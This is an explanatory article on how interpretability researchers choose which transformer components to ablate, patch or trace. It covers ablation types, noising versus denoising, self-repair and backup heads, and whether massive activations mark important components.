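# How to choose which parts of a neural network to ablate or trace

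## What does it mean to intervene on a component, and why must researchers choose?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. In their basic experiment, called an intervention, they change one internal part of the network during a run and measure what happens to the output. Each test takes computation, and a language model has anywhere from a few hundred to billions of parts, depending on how finely one divides it. So researchers usually rank the parts by a measure that takes less computation, such as activation size or a gradient, and intervene only on those near the top.

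Researchers who choose components by an unreliable sign will miss important ones. For example, regions of a network that look smooth or regular might hold the computations that matter, or they might be "mechanistically empty", with no causal role in the behaviour under study. Both terms need definitions, because "mechanistically empty" is not an established term and "smooth" has at least four meanings.

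### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its own result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions, leaving out normalisation:

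x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each part of the model adds its output to a running vector, so the final vector is a sum of contributions, and it makes sense to ask what any one part contributed. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The attention step consists of heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to each available position in the text and brings in a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the incoming vector and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

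Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for other units. One is a direction in activation space, which is a fixed combination of the activation vector's entries. Researchers can measure or change how far an activation extends along it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. A "component" can be any of these units, from a whole layer down to a feature.

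### Ablation, patching and tracing

In ablation, the bluntest intervention, the researcher replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, usually zero or its average over many prompts, and lets the rest of the model run. In their practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer the average, since nothing is special about an activation of zero. But in most situations they would rather not ablate, because an activation carries many facts at once and ablation can disturb all of them. For example, while a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

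Activation patching is more selective. The researcher replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a contrasting prompt, so that only the difference between the prompts changes. One of the guide's pairs swaps a single name:

- Clean: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" (answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to" (answer: John)

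Both prompts call for a name next, so patching finds components that deal with who gave the milk to whom and misses those that only make some name likely. The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *PatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment with three runs. The first two use one prompt each, and the third uses one of the prompts with a single activation copied in from the run on the other. Testing another component requires repeating only the third run.

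Researchers can patch in two directions. Inserting a corrupted value into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour, while inserting a clean value into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If inserting one head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the difference to +1, the head's causal effect under that intervention is −2. Inserting the same head's clean output into the corrupted run might raise the difference by 2, or it might have no effect.

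Heimersheim and Nanda explain the mismatch with logic gates. Suppose two components feed a third. If the third needs both inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, because the other is still corrupted. If either input is enough (an OR gate), restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Models contain OR-like arrangements. In the name task, when researchers ablate a "name mover" head, which copies the right name to the output, a backup head partly compensates. They cite a finding that such backups recover about 70% of the original effect, in which case an ablation would show only about 30% of the first head's real effect.

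An intervention's apparent effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Components add to the residual stream, so their effects roughly add in logits but not in probabilities. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes in its section on metrics, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

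Patching components one at a time identifies individual components, while circuit tracing also looks for the connections between them. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. In path patching, the researcher replaces an activation but lets the change reach only one chosen downstream component. This separates component A's effect through component B from its direct effect on the output. To check a proposed circuit, the researcher patches everything outside it at once and sees whether the behaviour remains.

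### What it would cost to test everything

Exhaustively patching k components across n prompts takes on the order of n × k runs of the model (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimensions of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, so we can count its components. The row for features assumes a dictionary sixteen times as wide as the model's 4,096-number residual stream.

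| Component | Number in OLMo-7B | Runs for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 32 layers × 32 = 1,024 | 102,400 |
| MLP neurons | 32 layers × 11,008 = 352,256 | about 35 million |
| Sparse features (assumed) | 32 layers × 65,536 = 2,097,152 | about 210 million |

At a hundred runs a second, testing all the heads takes 17 minutes, all the neurons four days, and all the features more than three weeks. Researchers therefore don't strictly have to choose among the heads in a model this size.

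Testing every component becomes difficult with finer units and longer prompts. The counts in the table assume that each component is patched at all token positions together. Treating each position as a separate site multiplies those counts by the prompt's length. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the number of neuron sites in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, at 2.7 billion for a single 1,024-token prompt. The number of joint interventions grows even faster. For example, OLMo-7B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs.

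### What a ranking is for, and how to score it

Kramár and colleagues describe the usual remedy, in which researchers quickly estimate every component's effect, rank the components by the estimate, and run real patches from the top down. Their own estimate, attribution patching, uses gradients. Ranking a component too high wastes one patch, which exposes the mistake, but a component ranked too low never gets patched, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

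Recall fits this purpose most directly: of the components with the K largest true effects, what share did the ranking place in its own top K? Rank correlation compares the whole order. Kendall's tau, a common version, takes all pairs of components and subtracts the share that the two rankings order differently from the share that they order alike, so that 1 means identical orders and 0 no relation. Faithfulness scores the chosen components as a set. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

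f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 matches the full model.

Some components push against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a faithfulness, f, above 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore separate two aims by computing two summaries of f over a range of circuit sizes. The area under f rewards finding helpful components, and the area between f and 1 penalises any departure from the full model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the second summary can penalise a method for correctly identifying harmful components, because the method will put them in the circuit, which can lower f.

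Recall and rank correlation can differ because tau gives every pair equal weight, including the many pairs in which neither component has much effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient-based rankings of attention heads with the results of real patching. Tau ranged from only 0.35 to 0.72 across models and tasks, yet on the name task in GPT-2 the ranking recovered 95% of the top twenty heads. Even with a good average score, a ranking can badly misplace an individual head. One head in that task, which detects repeated tokens, had the 7th largest true effect but ranked 27th in the estimate, so a top-twenty list would omit it.

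Faithfulness can diverge from both, because a set of components may not behave like the sum of its members. Two heads in an OR arrangement may each show almost no effect under noising, so neither is selected, and the circuit fails without them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) warn in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that accurate estimates of single effects do not imply a faithful circuit. A method built for faithfulness can also estimate single effects poorly. They tested one such method and found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching at scoring individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks.

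Choosing the more faithful circuit can also mislead researchers. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit gave the intact model's answer less often on unseen prompts. Some of these reversals may come from comparing two different measures, since faithfulness here meant similarity of the whole output distribution and the test on unseen prompts counted matching answers. But when Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's internal signals in 100 selected reversals, the more faithful circuit did better in 96 of them. A good part of the problem seems to be that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it.

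### Empty for which behaviour, under which interventions?

A component is mechanistically empty for a behaviour if no intervention in a stated set, whether on that component alone or together with others, changes the chosen measure of the behaviour. The claim has no definite meaning unless researchers specify the behaviour, the measure and the set of interventions.

In the pair of prompts about John and Mary, the first eight tokens, up to the full stop after "store", are the same in both versions. A model of this kind computes each position only from the text up to that point, so the activations at those eight positions are also identical, and patching them changes nothing. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that those positions don't matter. If "Mary" were changed to "Alice" in the first sentence instead, the activations from that name onwards would differ and might well matter.

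Patching sites one at a time can miss interactions that a joint patch could reveal. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers a site A that feeds a site B, with their outputs summarised by single numbers, a and b. When A is patched, B is recomputed from the new value, but when B is patched, A stays at its clean value a₀. If the connection is linear, with b = ma + c, single patches can only reach states on the lines b = ma + c and a = a₀. The interaction (a − a₀)(b − ma − c) is zero on both lines, so no single patch can detect it. If the true mechanism could be any cubic polynomial in the site values, patching one site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible mechanisms with two sites and 71.4% with five.

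In 185 runs on three real models of up to 9 billion parameters, single patches always picked up some trace of such interactions, but often very little. In 171 of the runs, the predicted interaction was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when the researchers patched both sites. Yet in a direct test on one link of the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small, changing an upstream head altered the name mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Kadu and colleagues call that result exploratory, and it concerns one link in a small model, but it suggests that a null result from single patches is decent evidence that nothing is there, though well short of proof.

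### Four meanings of "smooth"

Janiak and colleagues took a model's activations on two prompts, A and B, and interpolated between them using A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed near either end but changed sharply in between. Within the flat regions near the ends, small changes to the activation have little effect. The activation would count as empty only if the output also stayed nearly the same under replacements large enough to leave the region.

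The activations for a family of related concepts, such as the months, may lie on a line, a circle or a helix. Researchers call this shape a representation manifold. Later layers may or may not use it. If they don't, a researcher could move an activation from the position for March to the position for June without changing the model's answers about months.

**A straight path.** King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, follow the hidden state x_k from token to token within a layer. They take the steps v_k = x_(k+1) − x_k and define curvature as the angle between one step and the next:

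c_k = arccos( v_(k+1) · v_k / (‖v_(k+1)‖ ‖v_k‖) )

An angle of zero means a straight path. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) applies the same idea to a single word's path from layer to layer, which is a different measure from the angle across tokens, and the two may disagree. A straight stretch contributes nothing to the behaviour only if researchers can bend it, or ablate the components that produce it, without affecting that behaviour. The angle alone cannot establish this because it ignores the length of the steps, and a layer can push the vector a long way without turning it.

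**A flat loss** concerns the model's weights, whereas the other three meanings concern its activations. The loss is the error that training minimises, and it is flat around the weights if small changes to them barely raise it. Weights would be empty in this sense if researchers could remove or drastically alter them and leave the behaviour intact. But the loss is an average over a lot of text. A behaviour that matters in one passage out of a million barely affects it, so weights that seem unimportant by this measure could still produce that behaviour.

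## Do different interventions agree on which components matter?

Researchers score a ranking of components by comparing it with the results of real interventions, so the score means little unless different interventions produce similar rankings. The few strongest components are often the same across interventions. The order of the rest depends on the value that replaces a component's output, whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt, and how other components respond to the change.

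### What each kind of ablation asks

A head's output consists of its average over a set of prompts and a part that varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A head whose output always indicates "English text" would therefore look important under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation over English prompts. Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. The model really produces this replacement value, but it contains information about the wrong prompt.

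Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Replacing an output deletes information about the prompt, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. They want to measure only the deletion, so they use the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = argmin_a E_x [ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on prompt x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. Gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, finds the constant a* that minimizes the average L. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Resampling, for instance, averages the loss over many constants, and that average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

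| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | What happens if the component is switched off completely? |
| Mean | Its average over some prompts | What does the model lose without the part that varies between those prompts? |
| Resample | Its value on a random prompt | What happens if the component carries information about the wrong prompt? |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant | How well could the model do without information from this component? |

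For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the loss that zero ablation caused, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. By this measure, most of the harm from zeroing a typical component comes from the misleading replacement value.

Interventions disagree less about how components rank than about how large their effects are. Li and Janson compared each method with patching from a prompt in which random names replace the originals. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Patching from such a prompt is an imperfect reference because the replacement still carries some information about the original prompt. But it changes the least unrelated information, so its low correlation with zero ablation is evidence against ranking components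 that way.

The choice of intervention seems to matter less for the top-ranked components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing the five most important heads for grade-school maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance by about 41%, while replacing them with their means cut it by about 36%. Zeroing five random heads cut it by about 6%. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), which divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tests factual recall, the first MLP layer ranked first under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between prompts. One exception is *Thinking Sparks!*, where mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary tests.

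Scores for whole circuits depend more on the ablation method, because researchers replace everything outside the circuit at once and the spoofing accumulates. For name-task circuits with 1,000 connections, Li and Janson got a loss under optimal ablation that was 32% lower than with matched-prompt patching, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. The method also affected how well the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand compared with others. Under the older methods, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

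The unit of ablation also matters. In the original test of that hand-built circuit, replacing whole heads outside it preserved 87% of the logit difference, whereas cutting the individual connections outside it gives close to 150%. Results also depend on the replacement activations. In Pythia 2.8B, on prompts that ask which of three sports an athlete plays, mean ablation leaves accuracy at 33% (chance), while resampling reduces it to 0% because the inserted activations favour some other sport.

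### Noising and denoising measure different quantities

As Heimersheim and Nanda showed with logic gates, noising (inserting corrupted values) and denoising (restoring clean ones) can give different answers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure that difference. It starts from the fact that the residual stream and the other heads in a component's layer carry information around the component, and later layers combine that information with the component's output.

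Write Y(r, h) for the logit difference when the rest of the model is in state r and the component's output is h, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. Noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction effect:

INT = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

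NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction effect (INT) is how much a component's influence changes when the rest of the model switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Computing it takes four runs, two of which can be reused for every component.

In one example, a gate has two inputs, one for the component and one for the rest of the model. Both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

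| Gate | Y(1,1) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(0,0) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros mark the blind spots: noising misses the component in the OR gate, and denoising misses it in the AND gate.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what controls the size of the interaction:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, δ_B is how far everything that bypasses it moves, and H̄ is the average curvature of the output measure between the four runs. The interaction is nearly zero when the prompts are very similar, because both movements are small, and it is zero when the later layers act linearly over that range, however different the prompts are.

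To see what this does to rankings, they patched every head in both directions and correlated the two orders.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Name task, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

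Researchers call the name task indirect-object identification. For subject-verb agreement, the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and it hardly matters which way researchers patch. With a correlation of 0.15, a head's place in one ranking barely predicts its place in the other.

How the interventions disagree about a head's importance depends on the head's function. In the table below, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

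| Head | Job | NIE (rank) | PIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) |
| L8H6 | Steers the copying away from the repeated name | 1.21 (1) | −0.02 (133) |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) |
| L3H0 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.54 (5) | 0.00 (63) |

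The name movers behave like inputs to an OR gate. When a researcher corrupts only L9H6, the second-strongest name mover, the rest of the model more than compensates, so noising ranks that head third from the bottom. The heads that detect the repeated name behave like inputs to an AND gate. Restoring one of them in a run without a repeated name has no effect, because there is no repetition to detect and the heads that would use the result are still corrupted.

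Using more similar prompts would bring the two rankings closer, but it can hide components that matter. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, a name still repeats, so patching the detection heads has less effect. All four induction heads then drop out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when all the names change. Close agreement between noising and denoising can therefore mean that the prompts were too alike to reveal part of the mechanism.

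Researchers often test their methods on small transformers whose weights a compiler called Tracr has derived from a written program, because they then know the right answer in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs from the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for circuit discovery, and found that every interaction was below 0.00001 in 99 of them. The compiler stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add up. A method that ignores interactions can do well on those 99 programs and still fail on a trained language model, where the ranking of heads can change almost completely with the direction of patching. High scores on compiled programs are therefore weak evidence that a heuristic will work elsewhere.

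Components that researchers patch together can also interact. Corrupting the 26 heads of the published name-task circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number describes the contribution of the other 118 heads, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is working. Corrupting them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, since they then pushed the output towards the wrong name.

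### Backup heads and self-repair

OR-like behaviour is common in language models, where it is called self-repair. After an ablation, later components change their behaviour and make up for part of the loss. The best-known case is again the name task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the margin for the right name fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also removed the eight heads that earlier researchers had labelled as backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

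The label "backup" covers heads that behave differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect before and after corrupting the name movers. Three of the four that most resemble name movers hardly changed. L10H2 did act as a backup, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. But the largest change they report came from L10H7, which isn't a backup. It normally works against the right name, but its effect rose from −1.25 to +0.27 after the corruption. So a good deal of the compensation in this circuit seems to come from a head that stops working against the right name.

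McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. For 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed, and then ablated the layer. Ablation usually did less damage than the direct effect implied, even though it can also break later layers. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promotes that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

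Earlier researchers had suspected dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so might teach it to work without them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because this model was trained without it.

Some self-repair involves no other component at all. Before a model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the resulting change for a head in the last layer as

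Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The enlargement adds 0.30 and the missing head takes away 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. An ablation would show less than half of the head's contribution, although nothing has taken over its job.

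"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" estimates that when a head is ablated, normalisation makes up for around 30% of its direct effect on average, though the paper treats this figure as a rough guide. The compensation depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, among the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Some of the self-repair that researchers have recorded may therefore be a by-product of zero ablation.

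### Is compensation a single mechanism?

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary training text, in several model families, and found that self-repair was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be nearly absent on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another. Besides normalisation, they traced some of it to small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less once the head is removed. These neurons also varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested. They concluded that a single clear mechanism for self-repair was unlikely.

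Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation obscures the importance of one or two neurons in each model they studied. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons with a surprisingly large role. Replacing these neurons' activations with their values on the partner statement removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's margin between "true" and "false".

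They then varied the core neurons gradually. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m and difference Δ = a′ − a, any replacement value v corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. If a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, replacing the 6 with an average of 4 is a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, well past the value for the false statement. For another pair with activations of 5 and 4, the same average of 4 is a dose of −1, and zero is a dose of −9. The same ablation therefore gives different prompts different doses, which could account for some of the erratic results.

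At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, in a model where the core neurons had received the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Between −1 and 1, the contribution E followed a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core signal weakens, and one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. The lines were fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range. Of 81 directions in activation space that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In Gemma, one counterweight's contribution rose from −2.1 in the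 intact model to +3.9 as the dose fell. On this account, it responded to the core at the same rate throughout, although a single ablation would make it look as if it had switched on to compensate.

Evidence beyond the fitted lines also supports this. The size of γ correlated with how closely the core neuron's output weights match the later component's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so the weights partly reveal the coupling before any intervention. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Strong opposition also seems to be normal in intact models. Across 18 models in Oskin (2026), *Through the Looking Glass*, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

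The evidence still doesn't fully support the claim of a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions because the weights link them to words for truth and falsehood, and most of the results come from one task. The linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and zero ablation can correspond to a dose far outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's earlier figure, because they swapped activations, which need not shorten the residual vector, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed a head's normal output.

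A linear response also can't explain all the results on the name task. If the later layers were linear throughout, the interaction effect would be zero, but for L9H9 it is −2.28. Both findings can be true because a component may respond linearly to one neuron while the slope of that response depends on the rest of the model.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split compensation into parts that add up exactly to the total. When they ablated the ten strongest name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Heads known to suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. All other heads and MLP layers together supplied 0.51, which could include further counterweights, and normalisation supplied most of the rest. But when they removed the ablated heads' output only from the direct input of the main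 backup heads, those backups barely responded, so the ablation must affect them through other components. The match between weights that Ahmad and colleagues found covers only the direct route. Standing opposition probably explains a large share of self-repair, with normalisation and indirect responses explaining the rest.

### What a null result shows

If ablating a component leaves the output unchanged, then on the prompts tested, and with the rest of the model intact, the behaviour doesn't depend on the component having its usual value instead of the replacement. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding more than that. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits to the right name, and the margin rose by about 0.05. Judged only by the effect of ablation, as is usual, those heads would count as unimportant.

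Ablation may understate a component's contribution less in larger models. Removing the same 0.5-logit contribution from Pythia-12B lowered the output by about 0.38 logits. Some heads in Pythia-12B still compensated for ablation, though. In a separate test with a somewhat larger ablation, preventing selected heads from responding increased the drop by about 0.30 logits.

A null result is more informative when it comes from a more damaging ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage of any method that ignores the prompt, so a component that shows no loss under zero ablation or resampling will also show none under optimal ablation, but one that shows no loss under optimal ablation may still show some under the other two. This inference requires a measure of loss that can't be negative, such as the distance between the model's output distributions with and without the ablation. An average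 logit difference can be near zero because large effects on different prompts cancel. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the name-task circuit, the denoising effect varied between prompts by more than its average size.

Patching in both directions, with prompts that differ enough to engage the whole mechanism, finds the components that a single direction misses in OR and AND gates. But a component that shows no effect in either direction can still matter. For example, suppose a behaviour needs A together with either B or C. Corrupting C in the clean run changes nothing because B is enough, and restoring C in the corrupted run changes nothing because A is missing. Once B is removed from the clean run, though, the behaviour depends on C.

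Gong and colleagues prove a general version of this point. In the intact model, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects, so no score computed from those quantities can distinguish them. They can be distinguished by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the components it might back up, and checking whether its effect grows. On the name task, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

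The test works only if researchers remove the right components first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. A component that passes every single-site test may therefore well be empty, and the evidence for this gets stronger each time researchers remove a plausible partner and the component's effect doesn't grow.

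## Does a large activation or weight mark an important component?

The simplest way to pick candidates is by the size of their activations or weights. One run of the model yields every activation, and researchers don't have to compute gradients or decide which behaviour they want to explain. Ranking weights doesn't require running the model. Zhang and colleagues call this approach magnitude analysis and treat it as a filter before closer inspection.

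| Measure | Calculation | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw size | ‖a‖, the length of the activation vector, or its largest entry | One run |
| Change between prompts | ‖a − a′‖, where a′ is the activation on a contrasting prompt | Two runs |
| Activation times outgoing weight | a (w · u) | One run and a target token |
| Activation frequency | Share of tokens on which a feature is active | Runs over a sample of text |

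In the third measure, a is a neuron's activation, w is the neuron's output vector, and u is the vector the model uses to compute the target token's logit. The product estimates the neuron's direct contribution to that logit. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour exploratory project on Gemma-2-2B, acknowledges that this leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers.

### Size, change and effect

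Suppose two neurons, A and B, affect the logit difference in a straight line, with these invented values:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the clean prompt | 100 | 2 |
| Activation on the corrupted prompt | 98 | 1 |
| Logit difference per unit of activation | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Change between prompts | 2 | 1 |
| Activation times outgoing weight | 5 | 3 |
| Effect of zero ablation | −5 | −3 |
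| Effect of patching in the corrupted value | −0.1 | −1.5 |

A ranks above B by raw size, by change between prompts, and by activation times outgoing weight. Zero ablation gives the same order. But B accounts for fifteen times as much of the difference between the two prompts, because A contributes nearly the same amount to both. Only the change times the outgoing weight ranks B first.

In a real network, one outgoing weight doesn't capture how all the later layers respond, so researchers usually multiply the change by a gradient instead. In the project on Gemma-2-2B, changing the 100 neurons that ranked highest on that product moved the target logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. The researcher had learned very little from activation patterns alone, because most neurons were active on many unrelated tokens.

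### Massive activations and attention sinks

Real models contain extreme versions of neuron A. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical entry of the residual stream has a size of about 0.2, but the largest is around 2,600. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. They found at most four per prompt in this model, always in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

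They changed these few numbers at the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. So the model depends on these activations being large, but their small variations from prompt to prompt hardly matter. A researcher who zeroed them would rank them first for any task, but one who patched between two prompts with the same first token would find no effect at that token, as with any shared opening.

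The collapse doesn't happen in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test more widely:

| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Perplexity, set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
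| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Replacing the activations with their average instead of zero left all six perplexities unchanged to two decimal places. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell in advance which models would collapse. So size doesn't predict the effect of removing an activation, even among activations a thousand times larger than normal.

Where these activations do matter, it seems to be because of how attention works. The weights that a head assigns to earlier positions must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models often learn to put this weight on the first token or another token with little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

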